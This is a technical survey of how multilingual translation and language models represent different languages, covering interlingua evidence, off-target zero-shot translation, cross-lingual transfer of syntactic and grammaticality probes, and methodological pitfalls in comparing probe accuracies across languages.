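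Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, studied a network that Google had trained on 25 billion sentence pairs between English and 102 other languages. They averaged each sentence's encoder vectors and used SVCCA to compare languages on about 3,000 sentences available in every language. The representations clustered by language family, and by branch within each family. Serbian and Croatian were nearest neighbours even at the input layer, although they were written in different alphabets in the data. When the network translated into English, its representations of the source languages became more similar towards the top of the encoder but remained far from identical. Kudugunta and colleagues suggest that the languages occupy only partly overlapping subspaces.

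A second result is harder to reconcile with an interlingua. When the network translated the *same* English sentences into different languages, its representations of those sentences became less similar from layer to layer.

Some dependence on the target is unavoidable in this design. The token naming the target language enters through the encoder, so if the encoder's output were identical for German and Italian, the decoder would have no way of telling which to write. A constant shift, the same for every sentence, would be enough to carry that information, though, and SVCCA ignores constant shifts. The drop in similarity therefore suggests that the target language also changes how sentences are arranged relative to each other. (A cruder comparison, token by token, did not show the drop at the encoder's top layer. Kudugunta and colleagues think this may be an artifact of the cruder method.)

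### Translations into the wrong language

The language signal is a vector, so it can take intermediate values. When Johnson and colleagues blended the vectors of the Russian and Belarusian language tokens, the system translated an English sentence into Ukrainian at some intermediate settings.

The signal can also get lost. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a network on translations between English and ten other languages, then tested the 90 directions without English. On average, 29% of the translations were off-target, meaning in the wrong language. From Turkish to Gujarati, the rate was 95%. Of the off-target outputs, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the source sentence.

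Chen and colleagues then gave the encoder the same French sentences with different target tokens and plotted its outputs. Only the versions meant for Turkish and Romanian formed tight clusters, while the others were mixed with each other and with those meant for English. Their explanation is that the decoder gets no clear language signal from this mixed region and defaults to English, which it produced most often in training. On a plot like this, a network that does not clearly represent the target language looks much like one that has learned an interlingua.

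Off-target output, meaning text in the wrong language, was more common between languages that used similar tokens. Giving each language its own output tokens cut the average off-target rate from 29% to 5%, but BLEU rose only from 10.2 to 12.4. Training on machine-made translations for the language pairs missing from the training data cut the rate to 1% and raised BLEU to 16.4. Off-target output therefore explains only part of the weakness of zero-shot translation.

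### Building an interlingua on purpose

*A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (Lu, Keung and colleagues, 2018) implements the classical interlingua design with neural networks. Each language has its own encoder and decoder, and one shared layer between them converts every sentence, whatever its length, into 50 vectors. The system uses no tokens to identify the source or target language.

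The shared layer was not enough to create an interlingua. When Lu and colleagues trained the network only on translations into and out of English, zero-shot translation between French and Russian scored below 1 BLEU. The English decoder received only sentences from other languages, and the other decoders received only English sentences. Because no decoder received both the German and English versions of a sentence, training did not push their vectors to be similar. Lu and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to reproduce sentences in their original language.

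They also tested zero-shot probe transfer by training a sentiment classifier on the shared layer's vectors for 5,000 English Yelp reviews, then applying it to German and French reviews. It correctly classified 89.2% of the German reviews and 91.1% of the French ones, almost as many as a classifier that worked on English translations of the reviews. However, 86.7% of the German reviews and 88.5% of the French ones were positive, so always answering "positive" would have done nearly as well.

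In *Improving Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation on Language-specific Encoders-Decoders*, Liao, Shi and colleagues (2021) shared the top six of nine encoder layers instead of adding a new layer. Translation training alone again failed, with an average zero-shot score of 0.56, although translations into and out of English scored 33.26. Adding a copying task raised the zero-shot score to 12.12. A harder task, restoring sentences with missing, masked and reordered words, raised it to 30.58. Penalizing differences between the languages' representations added only another 0.3.

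The table gives BLEU scores, which are comparable only within a row. The first two columns of scores are zero-shot.

| Test | Fully shared network | With interlingua layers | Through English | Trained on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, Portuguese to Spanish | 24.8 | – | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Johnson and colleagues, Spanish to Japanese | 9.1 | – | 18.0 | – |
| Lu and colleagues, UN documents, six directions | 10.4 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 35.4 |
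| Liao and colleagues, European Parliament, six directions | 27.3 | 31.2 | 29.9 | – |
| Liao and colleagues, UN documents, six directions | 28.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 | – |

Lu and colleagues took their three comparison scores from another group's paper, so part of their large advantage over the fully shared network may come from other differences in training. Liao and colleagues trained their own comparison networks with the same number of layers and found an advantage of about four points. Their interlingua layers performed better than translating through English for German, French and Spanish, but not for Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

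### Neutral, or already in the target language?

Some researchers had found that encoder outputs cluster by meaning, others that they cluster by target language. Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024), in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, argue that both are right. They had networks "translate" sentences into their own language and used the encoder's output as a reference point. For example, a German sentence with the token for German shows what a fully German representation looks like. An English sentence with the token for German became more similar to this reference from layer to layer, and in the top layers the target language mattered more than the source. Sentences with the same meaning do meet, but in a region that belongs to the target language. (SVCCA, which they used to measure similarity, ignores where points lie, so the claim about separate regions rests on t-SNE plots.)

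In zero-shot directions, the regions overlapped around the representations for translation into English, which fits the off-target results. Adding a small learned vector for the target language near the top of the encoder raised zero-shot BLEU from 5.04 to 7.92 on a dataset of 100 languages, while scores for directions involving English hardly changed. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) takes this further by pairing each source token with an extra slot meant to carry the token's meaning into the target language's space.

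This may all depend on where the designers put the target-language token. Qu and colleagues note that several newer translation models tell the encoder the source language but give the target language only to the decoder. One is NLLB-200, a Meta model that covers about 200 languages. Its encoder has no information about the target language, so it cannot move a sentence towards it. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) probed this encoder with 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. It reports that a representation is approximately the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, and that the languages align best near the top of the encoder. That is much closer to an interlingua, although the inputs were single words and template sentences rather than ordinary text.

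Earlier work had suggested that general-purpose language models process different languages in a common space. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, translate through such a space. If they do, translation quality should depend on how well the model reads the source language and writes the target language, with no effect specific to the pair. A formula that adds one number for the source language and one for the target explained 93% of the variation in BLEU scores for Llama and 88% for Aya. But the same pattern could arise if the model used a separate route for each pair, and each route worked as well as the model's training in the two languages allowed.

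Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative. Training Llama on mostly Xhosa text without translations raised its Xhosa-to-English score from 16.84 to 24.81, while training on Xhosa–English translations raised it to 24.88. In a smaller Aya model, the text without translations gave 73% of the gain. This fits the results on purpose-built interlinguas, where single-language tasks made the shared layers useful for zero-shot translation. Language models do this kind of task throughout training. Brinton and colleagues still expect the models to use other mechanisms to translate too.

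### What a zero-shot score can establish

Zero-shot translation resembles probe transfer, with the decoder acting as the probe. Johnson and colleagues trained a network only from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, so its decoder learned to write Spanish only from encoded English sentences. It could not have produced passable Spanish from Portuguese unless the encoder put much of the same information in similar places for both languages. A shared subspace would not have been enough, because if the points within it had been swapped, like the French animals in the first section, the decoder would have written fluent Spanish with the wrong meaning.

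But the Portuguese sentence could be translated the same way whether it ends up in a neutral space, one organised around English or one close to Spanish, so the score can't be used to tell what the common representation is like. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a translation can preserve the meaning but be in the wrong language. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, a French sentence about a poll on whether Australia should become a republic was translated accurately into English instead of German. Such a translation scores close to zero against a German reference.

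Liao and colleagues trained a network on English, French and Spanish, froze it, and then added German by training only German's own layers, on English–German translations alone. German-to-Spanish translation scored 30.2, compared with 30.5 when they trained all four languages together, even though the Spanish decoder had never received German input. One new encoder and decoder connected German to every other language, which is the advantage the classical interlingua promised. The representation cannot be specific to Spanish, because the encoder does not receive the name of the target language. It could still be organised around English, the only language that linked German to the others in training. Ruling that out would require repeating the experiment with a network in which no single language is the hub.

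## Does a probe trained on one language work on another?

Translation researchers train the encoder and decoder together, so the encoder's representations can adapt to the decoder. When a probe is trained on a frozen model, only the probe's weights change, so success on a second language must come from what the model had already encoded. Many of the best-known results on cross-lingual transfer come from experiments that did not freeze the model.

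### Fine-tuned and frozen models

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned all of mBERT to label parts of speech in one language, then tested it on others. After training on English, it labelled 91.6% of Italian words correctly, but only 49.4% of Japanese words. After training on Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, it labelled 91.1% of Hindi words correctly, with no labelled examples in Hindi's script.

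Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the successes. On another task, finding names in text, a BERT model trained only on English scored near zero when the two languages used different scripts, but mBERT scored between 40% and 70% even for language pairs with almost no tokens in common.

Fine-tuning also changes the representations, sometimes by a lot, so the 91.1% reflects both what mBERT had already learned and the effects of fine-tuning. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) argues for separating the two. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT* (Xu, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared how mBERT represents grammatical relations in 24 languages. Fine-tuning on English moved the representations of the same relations in English and Spanish closer together. After fine-tuning on Polish, the distances from English to the other languages no longer correlated significantly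 with their original values.

Transfer scores may not differ much between frozen and fine-tuned models. When Riemenschneider and Frank repeated the transfer tests on their arithmetic models with full fine-tuning, the average accuracies changed by less than 0.05. The models trained only on addition stayed at chance, so fine-tuning did not create the missing alignment. Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) kept mBERT frozen when they trained taggers and parsers on it for *From Zero to Hero*, because this worked slightly better.

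Pires and colleagues also ran one experiment without fine-tuning. They averaged the token vectors within each of 5,000 English sentences and their German translations, then computed the mean difference between the two languages. When they added this difference to an English sentence's vector, the nearest German sentence was the correct translation more than half the time at all but the lowest layers. Much of the difference between the languages is therefore a constant shift, which can put a probe's threshold in the wrong place without changing how the probe ranks sentences.

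### Reading a parse tree from distances

Recovering the structure of a whole sentence is a harder test for a probe. A dependency parse links each word except the root to the word it depends on, its head. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", *chef* is one step from *was* in the tree, while *store*, the word right before *was*, is four steps away, through *to*, *ran* and *chef*.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether models encode such trees as distances. Their probe is a matrix B with k rows, one for each direction it keeps. It multiplies the vector h of each word, and the predicted distance between two words is the squared distance between the results:

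$$d_B(h_i,h_j)=\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert_2^2$$

Using sentences for which the correct parse is available, researchers adjust B to bring these predictions as close as possible to the number of steps in the tree, d_T:

$$\min_B\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl|d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)\bigr|$$

where |s_ℓ| is the number of words in sentence ℓ. For a new sentence, they compute the distance between every pair of words and join the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The attachment score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction and type.

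*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, reports that squared distances worked considerably better than plain ones. This may be because squared distances can represent any tree exactly if each link has its own axis. For example, *was* could be at (0, 0, 0, 0), *chef* at (1, 0, 0, 0), *ran* at (1, 1, 0, 0), *to* at (1, 1, 1, 0) and *store* at (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared distance from *was* to *store* is then 4, the number of links between them in the tree, while the plain distance is 2.

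A structural probe uses only distances within a sentence, so moving every French vector by the same amount doesn't affect its predictions, and it has no threshold that the shift could make wrong. Rotating the French vectors within the probe's subspace doesn't affect its predictions either. The vector from a French verb to its subject could point in the same direction as the vector from an English verb to its object, and an English probe would still recover the French tree. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that the two languages share a subspace, but not that corresponding words have aligned positions within it.

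### Eleven languages in mBERT

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes on mBERT in 11 languages and tested each probe on all the other languages. Their first baseline links each word to the next. Their second is a probe on a copy of mBERT with random weights in its attention layers. This second baseline is strong because the copy keeps the trained token vectors.

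The probes recovered trees best from layers 7 and 8 of 12. Accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 rows, so the syntactic subspace is a small part of mBERT's 768-dimensional space. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found a similar plateau in the middle layers of 13 models, but their English attachment scores peaked between 56% and 67%, below mBERT's 80.1%. Some of the difference may arise because most current models are decoders, which can't use later words.

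Raw transfer scores are hard to compare because the languages differ in how well even their own probes and the baselines do. It is more informative to express transfer as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{transfer}-\text{baseline}}{\text{in-language}-\text{baseline}}$$

Here the baseline is the stronger of the two for that language. A score of 0% means the transferred probe only matched the baseline, and 100% means it matched a probe trained on the test language. The normalised scores below are for the best single source language.

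| Test language | Baseline | Best other language | All ten others | Same language | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.3 | 75.8 (French) | 75.5 | 79.4 | 85% |
| Latvian | 53.0 | 73.2 (Czech) | 73.7 | 77.1 | 84% |
| Persian | 52.6 | 61.3 (Czech) | 63.3 | 70.7 | 48% |
| English | 57.4 | 65.4 (French) | 68.9 | 80.1 | 35% |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 51.1 (English) | 51.3 | 66.3 | 31% |
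| Average of all 11 | 54.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 76.8 | 62% |

On average, a probe trained on the best other language gained 13.7 of the possible 22.0 points, or 62%. This slightly overstates transfer, because Chi and colleagues picked the best source language after seeing the results. Training on all ten other languages required no such choice and gave 70%, though with more data.

The low English figure depends on the measure used. Chi and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words, which takes distant words into account. On that measure, the normalised score rises to 72% for English but only to 34% for Chinese.

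They conclude that the subspaces transfer across all the languages they examined, which overstates the results for some individual pairs. The attachment score was below the baseline in 22 of the 110 combinations of source and test language. For example, a probe trained on Arabic scored 47.2 on English, 10 points below the baseline. Only eight combinations were below the baseline by rank correlation, all involving Chinese.

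Chi and colleagues also compared the subspaces directly, by the average angle between them, which is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for perpendicular ones. The angle was smallest for French and Spanish, at about 54°, and largest for Czech and Chinese, at about 62°. For each test language, they ranked the source languages by angle and by attachment score, and the two rankings correlated at 0.78 on average. According to their appendix, the rankings include the test language itself, which always comes first in both. Without it, the average would be about 0.71.

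Even the French and Spanish subspaces are far from identical, although a French probe achieves most of the possible gain on Spanish. This may be because the average angle gives every direction the same weight, including those that barely affect the predicted distances. Angles also can't explain why transfer between two languages can work one way but not the other. The English probe scored 65.3 on Arabic, well above the baseline, but the Arabic probe failed on English.

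### Do the same relations point the same way?

To find out whether the relations are aligned as well, Chi and colleagues looked at the direction of the difference between a word's projected vector and its head's. Training the probe pushes the length of this difference towards 1 but doesn't constrain its direction. They used t-SNE to plot 100,000 of these difference vectors from all the languages together.

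The vectors formed clusters, many of which contained several languages. The clusters largely matched the labels of Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme with one set of grammatical relations for all languages. Subjects and objects, for instance, formed separate clusters, so one language's subjects were not grouped with another's objects. In the copy of mBERT with random weights, the vectors clustered by individual word instead, with English *for* in one cluster and French *pour* in another.

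Some clusters followed word order more than grammar. Adjectives before the noun clustered separately from adjectives after it. Phrases that say when or where something happened generally clustered with subjects if they came early in the sentence and with objects otherwise. All this comes from looking at t-SNE plots, and a simpler projection onto the two directions of greatest variation showed no clear pattern.

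Chi and colleagues tested adjective order separately on French, where adjectives can come before or after the noun. Probes trained on languages that put nearly all adjectives first, such as English and German, correctly linked 84.3% of French adjectives that come before their noun and 86.2% of those that come after. Probes trained on Arabic, Persian and Indonesian, where most adjectives follow the noun, scored 86.6% and 88.1%. The order in the training language made almost no difference. This fits with the separate clusters, because the two kinds of link can point in different directions and still have the same length. However, the test is lenient, because French adjectives usually stand right next to their nouns and a rule that linked all neighbouring words would also do well.

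### Which languages transfer well?

Pires and colleagues grouped languages by the order of subject, verb and object. Models fine-tuned on a language with the English order averaged 81.6% accuracy in part-of-speech tagging on other languages with that order, and 66.5% on languages that put the verb last. From this and a similar comparison of adjective order, they conclude that transfer is best between languages with the same word order. But models fine-tuned on a verb-last language did no better on other verb-last languages (64.2%) than on the rest (64.0%). The languages with the English order are mostly related European languages, while the verb-last languages range from Basque to Japanese, so relatedness may explain the gap in the first comparison as much as word order does.

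Lauscher and colleagues correlated transfer from English with several properties of the target language. The table's figures are for mBERT, which they fine-tuned for the last two tasks and froze for the others.

| Task | Similar grammar | Similar sound system | Amount of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Dependency parsing | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
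| Finding names | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

They conclude that transfer depends more on similarity between the languages for the first three tasks, and more on the amount of pretraining text for the other two. The middle column is a reason for caution, because mBERT learned from writing, so similar vowels and consonants probably stand in for something else, such as family relationship. Correlations can't separate these causes, because each task has only 11 to 14 target languages and languages close to English also tend to have more text. The published results give Hindi and Hebrew identical scores on the first three tasks for both models tested, which looks like a copying error.

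In another of their experiments, taggers trained on English averaged 67.2% on the other languages. Adding ten labelled sentences in the target language raised this to 80.2%, and adding 100 raised it to 87.1%. Training on those 100 sentences alone also gave 87.1%. The target-language representations therefore contained much of the information that the English-trained taggers missed, in a form that was easy to extract, but those taggers relied on the wrong features.

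Xu and colleagues compared 24 languages with one another instead of using only English as the source. They represented a grammatical relation as the difference between the vectors of a word and its head in layer 7 of mBERT. They then measured the distance between two languages by how far one language's labelled difference vectors would have to move to match the other's. This distance correlated at 0.80 with a distance that linguists had computed from abstract grammatical parameters. But an mBERT with random weights gave 0.68, so pretraining accounts for only part of the match. The distance also correlated strongly with how much accuracy a fine-tuned parser lost on the other language. The random version reached only 0.45 here, so this is better evidence that the learned representations matter.

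Next, Xu and colleagues predicted mBERT's distances between languages from 116 grammatical features. Word-order features were the most useful. The predictions correlated with the real distances at 0.89, compared with 0.68 for the standard URIEL measure of grammatical distance. That test may be too easy, because a language can appear in both the training and the test pairs. Xu and colleagues also used the predictions to rank source languages for five new languages. These rankings scored 77.0 out of 100, compared with 71.7 for URIEL's measure and 23.7 for similarity of sound systems.

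Other experiments had more mixed results. *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Pre-trained Multilingual Sentence Representations* (2019) found no clear link between grammatical similarity and parsing accuracy, but it averaged similarity over eight training languages, which could hide the effect of one closely related language. For tasks about word meaning, *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining text predicted transfer better than grammatical similarity did, although the two were highly correlated. *Match the Script, Adapt if Multilingual* (2022) tested 17 languages absent from pretraining and found that sharing a script with a pretraining language helped part-of-speech tagging, even across language families.

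For syntax, the evidence still suggests that transfer depends on grammatical similarity. *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence by rearranging parts of the training sentences. But grammatical distance can be misleading, since *The Score Is Not the Structure* found that probes for unusual languages work less well even on their own language.

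### Grammaticality in newer models

Most of these results come from mBERT. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested decoders from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families for a more abstract property, whether a sentence is grammatical. Their simple probe uses one direction, the mean vector of grammatical sentences minus the mean vector of ungrammatical ones. It classifies a sentence as grammatical if the sentence's vector has a positive dot product with this direction.

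When Li and Kim trained the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones in English, its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of 25 models, so the probe was not merely detecting improbable sentences.

They then added German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin for the five models with the strongest results. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than one trained on shuffled labels, by at least 5%. When they replaced probes trained on the other languages with probes trained on English, the share of successes hardly fell in the two Llama models but fell drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. When they tested every pair of the six languages, probes transferred between many of the pairs, but not in every model.

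Li and Kim link the strong transfer in Llama to its multilingual training data. This explanation fits OLMo, whose developers did not aim to train it on these languages, but it fits Qwen3-4B less well, because that model is also multilingual. Paganelli and colleagues' English probe for solvable mathematics problems, also trained on Qwen3-4B, still ranked examples well in nine other languages. Whether a probe transfers can therefore depend on the property it detects as well as on the model.

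A probe counted as successful can still be weak. Even within a single non-English language, the successful probes averaged about 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Li and Kim also used only the last layer, where the model has to prepare a word in a particular language. Syntax was easiest to read in the middle layers of mBERT, so some of the failed language pairs might succeed at an earlier layer.

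## When can probe accuracies be compared across languages?

Suppose a probe for passive sentences is right 92% of the time in one language and 85% of the time in another. If 90% of the first language's test sentences are active, always answering "active" would already score 90%, so the probe removes only 2 of the remaining 10 points of error, or 20%. If the other language's test sentences are half active and half passive, always giving the same answer scores 50%, so the probe removes 35 of 50 points, or 70%. In general,

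$$\text{errors removed}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{share of the largest class}}{1-\text{share of the largest class}}$$

Imbalances of this size occur in practice. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) built probing tasks for four languages in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*. They aimed for balanced classes but could not always find enough examples. The table gives the accuracy of always choosing the larger class, calculated from their class ratios.

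| Task | English | Turkish | Russian | Georgian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain a passive? | 50% | 86% | 67% | 66% |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 50% | 83% | 50% | – |

Even the corrected figure can mislead. On a test set of 90 active and 10 passive sentences, a probe that finds only two of the passives but labels every active sentence correctly scores 92%, and so does a probe that finds eight of the passives but mislabels six active sentences. On a balanced test set, they would score 60% and 87%. Balancing the test set is therefore safer than correcting the score afterwards.

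Serikov, Protasov and colleagues (2022), in *Universal and Independent*, extracted 1,927 probing datasets in 104 languages from Universal Dependencies. Because most were unbalanced, they used weighted F1, which averages a score for each class in proportion to the class's size. That doesn't solve the problem, since always choosing a class with 90% of the examples still scores 0.85. Two of the ten features that mBERT seemed to encode best, one specific to Polish and one to Welsh, were heavily skewed towards one class. (The paper's limitations section lists the same two features as poorly encoded, so it is unclear how mBERT really did on them.)

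### Size, genre and what a test contains

Serikov and colleagues had 1,048,162 examples for Latin and 79 for Akuntsu, a Tupian language that had some of the worst scores. If a fifth of the Akuntsu examples went into the test set, it would contain about 16, and a probe that guessed at random could easily score anywhere from 25% to 75%.

One remedy for unequal training data is to cut every language's training set to the size of the smallest. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues did this in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), using structural probes on mBERT in 13 languages. With the full treebanks, the attachment score was about 71 for Russian (48,814 training sentences) and about 52 for Turkish (3,664). When they cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences, scores fell in some layers for the largest treebanks, but the overall change was minimal. The size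 of the Turkish treebank therefore probably explains little of the gap.

Training set size seems to matter more for probes on whole sentences. Eger and colleagues ranked seven English sentence encoders by probe accuracy, using four kinds of classifier and training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 examples. The rankings depended on both choices. Scores from two of the classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes, correlated at only 0.20 on average. Logistic regression on about 10,000 examples agreed best with the other settings. With that setting, the encoders' English scores correlated weakly or not at all with their scores in Turkish, Russian and Georgian. But with only seven encoders, a missing correlation may just mean too little data.

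Treebanks in different languages also differ in genre. Şahin, Vania and colleagues (2019), in *LINSPECTOR*, point out that the largest Turkish treebank comes from news reports and novels, while the largest Finnish one is a collection of grammatical examples. In the treebanks they used, the average sentence has 11 words in Finnish and 29 in Spanish. To avoid using running text, they built most of their tests from single words in a dictionary-based resource. The suite has 15 tasks in 24 languages, though not every task exists in every language. Each test has 7,000 training, 2,000 development and 1,000 test examples. They left out any combination of language and feature with fewer than 10,000 examples.

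This equalises size and removes differences in genre, but the contents still differ. The Spanish entries were all verbs, while the Turkish ones included nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a probe for "number" tests different things in the two languages. Şahin and colleagues also removed words that were ambiguous for the feature being tested, such as the German *Teilnehmerinnen* (female participants), which has the same form in several cases. On average, 26% of the German forms were ambiguous, compared with 5% of the Finnish ones, so the German tests cover only the words that show their grammar most clearly.

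*Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) still uses these tests and plots accuracy by layer in a separate panel for each language. Comparing layers within one panel avoids most of the problems above, because the test data stay the same.

Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe*, used the same amount of running text from the same source for each language. They took 120,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of nine tasks in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They left out Arabic because its Wikipedia was too small. They used an automatic parser for the grammatical labels, and such parsers make more mistakes in some languages than in others, so the labels are not equally reliable.

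Ravishankar and colleagues probed sentence encoders that they had trained to imitate an English encoder on translated sentences. With one type of encoder, probes for whether the subject was singular or plural scored 70% in English, 76% in French and 60% in Russian. They have no firm explanation for why the French imitation beat the English original. The task may be easier in French because the article also shows number (*le*, *les*), unlike English "the". They suspect Russian scored lower because its word vectors were harder to map onto English than those of the other languages. If these explanations are right, we can learn little from either score about how the encoder represents number.

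### One label, different conventions

A treebank records linguists' decisions as well as facts about a language. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", Universal Dependencies (UD) makes *chased* the root and links it directly to *room*. Another scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes *has* the root and links *room* to *from*. Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes on the same sentences under both schemes. In mBERT's seventh layer, the average score was 3 points higher with UD. In the best layers, UD's advantage was more than 10 points for Italian and Japanese, while scores for Basque were slightly higher with SUD.

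The choice of scheme can thus change the gap between Italian and Basque by about 10 points for the same model, probably because the schemes disagree only about function words. Prepositions and similar words make up 25% of Japanese text and 2% of Basque text in these treebanks. Switching to SUD raises the average height of Japanese trees from 4.4 links to 8.2, but raises that of Basque trees only from 3.5 to 4.2. Full parsers did about equally well on both schemes (89.9 and 89.6), so SUD trees are not harder to learn in general.

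Conventions also vary within Universal Dependencies. Some treebanks have a separate feature for evidentiality, which marks how the speaker knows something, while the Bulgarian one treats it as a value of mood, so a "mood" probe has a different set of labels in Bulgarian. The labels for case differ too. German has four cases and Finnish has more than ten, so a random guess is right less often in Finnish. Serikov and colleagues found that mBERT did significantly worse on case in Hungarian and Amharic, whose sets of cases differ from the usual European ones. They conclude that mBERT favours features typical of western European languages, but a longer list of labels would lower the scores even if the model encoded case equally well.

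### Words in several pieces

A word-level probe needs one vector per word, but the tokenizer may have split the word into several tokens. Turkish *grubumuzdan* means "from our group" and consists of *grub* (group), *-umuz* (our) and the case ending *-dan* (from). If a tokenizer splits the word at these points, all three vectors in an encoder can carry information about case. In a decoder, only the last can, because the other two tokens are processed without access to the ending. A researcher who always used the first token's vector from a decoder would therefore find almost no information about case in Turkish, even if the model encoded it perfectly.

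*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) compares a word's first and last tokens on development data and keeps whichever works better, which was the last token for 98% of tasks. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) averages all of a word's tokens, so the more tokens a word has, the less its ending contributes to the vector. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) tests nine methods. A learned weighting of the tokens worked well for morphology, and a small recurrent network worked well for part-of-speech tagging in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Using the same method for every language therefore does not necessarily make the comparison fair.

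Linguistically informed tokenizers might help. According to *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023), several studies found that splitting words by statistics alone hurts models in languages with rich morphology, such as Arabic and Turkish. But designing such a tokenizer for each of about 100 languages would be too laborious.

### Translated test sets

Translating one test set into every language keeps the content the same but can make the labels wrong, as also happens with translated templates for testing facts. In one standard English task, the probe predicts whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, as in "This is my Eve Christmas". A German translator would probably write *Heiligabend*, a single word, so the translation would contain no swap but would still be labelled as having one. Eger and colleagues avoided this by building the task from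 sentences in each language.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, translated English test sets from SentEval, a widely used probing toolkit, into French and Chinese and recomputed labels on the translations. For sentence length, they recounted the tokens using segmentation rules suited to each language. This corrects the labels but may change how many sentences fall into each length class. They also used a task that labels sentences by whether their two halves have been swapped. Counting can't recover this label from a translation, so the label is correct only if the translator kept the halves in the same order.

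Their main comparison was less exposed to these problems. They zeroed about 1% of a model's weights, chosen for their importance across all three languages, and compared each language's probe scores before and after. The scores fell on all four tasks in all three languages. Mislabelled test data are unlikely to have caused these drops, though they could have made them look smaller.

### Unequal pretraining

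A model may encode a feature poorly in some language because it was trained on little text in that language. This is a confound for a linguist who wants to know if the model represents Urdu grammar differently, since the linguist has to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the amount of text. A developer who wants to know if a probe will work in Urdu doesn't need to separate them.

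Comparing probe accuracies across languages is hard with one multilingual model. *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (2021) correlates probe results with both similarity to English and the size of each language's Wikipedia, but these two factors tend to be correlated with each other, as they were in Lauscher and colleagues' study. Serikov and colleagues found that scores differed significantly between language families (p = 0.0005) but not between scripts (p = 0.52 for mBERT). They add that the features tested and dataset sizes could also explain differences.

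Kulmizev and colleagues also probed ELMo, an older kind of model, using separate versions, each trained on 20 million words of one language. Hindi scored highest, at 65. But the amounts of language were not exactly equal, because some languages express more in a single word. The Turkish word *katılamayanlardan*, for example, means roughly "one of those who cannot participate."

### Seventeen languages and 272 pairs

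Saman Rahbar's *The Score Is Not the Structure* avoided several of these problems from the start. The test sentences were minimal pairs, identical except for an error in verb agreement, so the classes were exactly balanced and had the same content. The model was XGLM-1.7B, a decoder that covers all 17 languages in the study. For each language, Rahbar trained a logistic regression on the middle layer's vector at the verb, using 180 pairs (163 for Basque).

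Transfer fell with typological distance (a correlation of −0.66), but the probes' accuracy on their own language also fell with that language's average distance from the others (−0.74). The first correlation therefore may not mean that distant languages share less. Own-language accuracy was 90.1% in Finnish, but below the 50% expected from guessing in four of the five most distant languages in the sample: Arabic (49.7%), Turkish (49.3%), Urdu (43.3%) and Hindi (37.5%). Poor transfer from Turkish to English could mean that the two languages encode agreement differently, or just that the Turkish probe never learned to detect it.

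Without the four languages, the correlation between transfer and distance was −0.47, and distance explained 22% of the variation instead of 43%. Resampling the remaining 13 languages gave an interval from −0.77 to +0.18. Removing the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation even when every probe works, so the drop does not show that half the original relationship was an artifact. A fair check would remove four equally distant languages with working probes, but the sample does not include four such languages. Rahbar therefore concludes only that these data cannot separate the two explanations.

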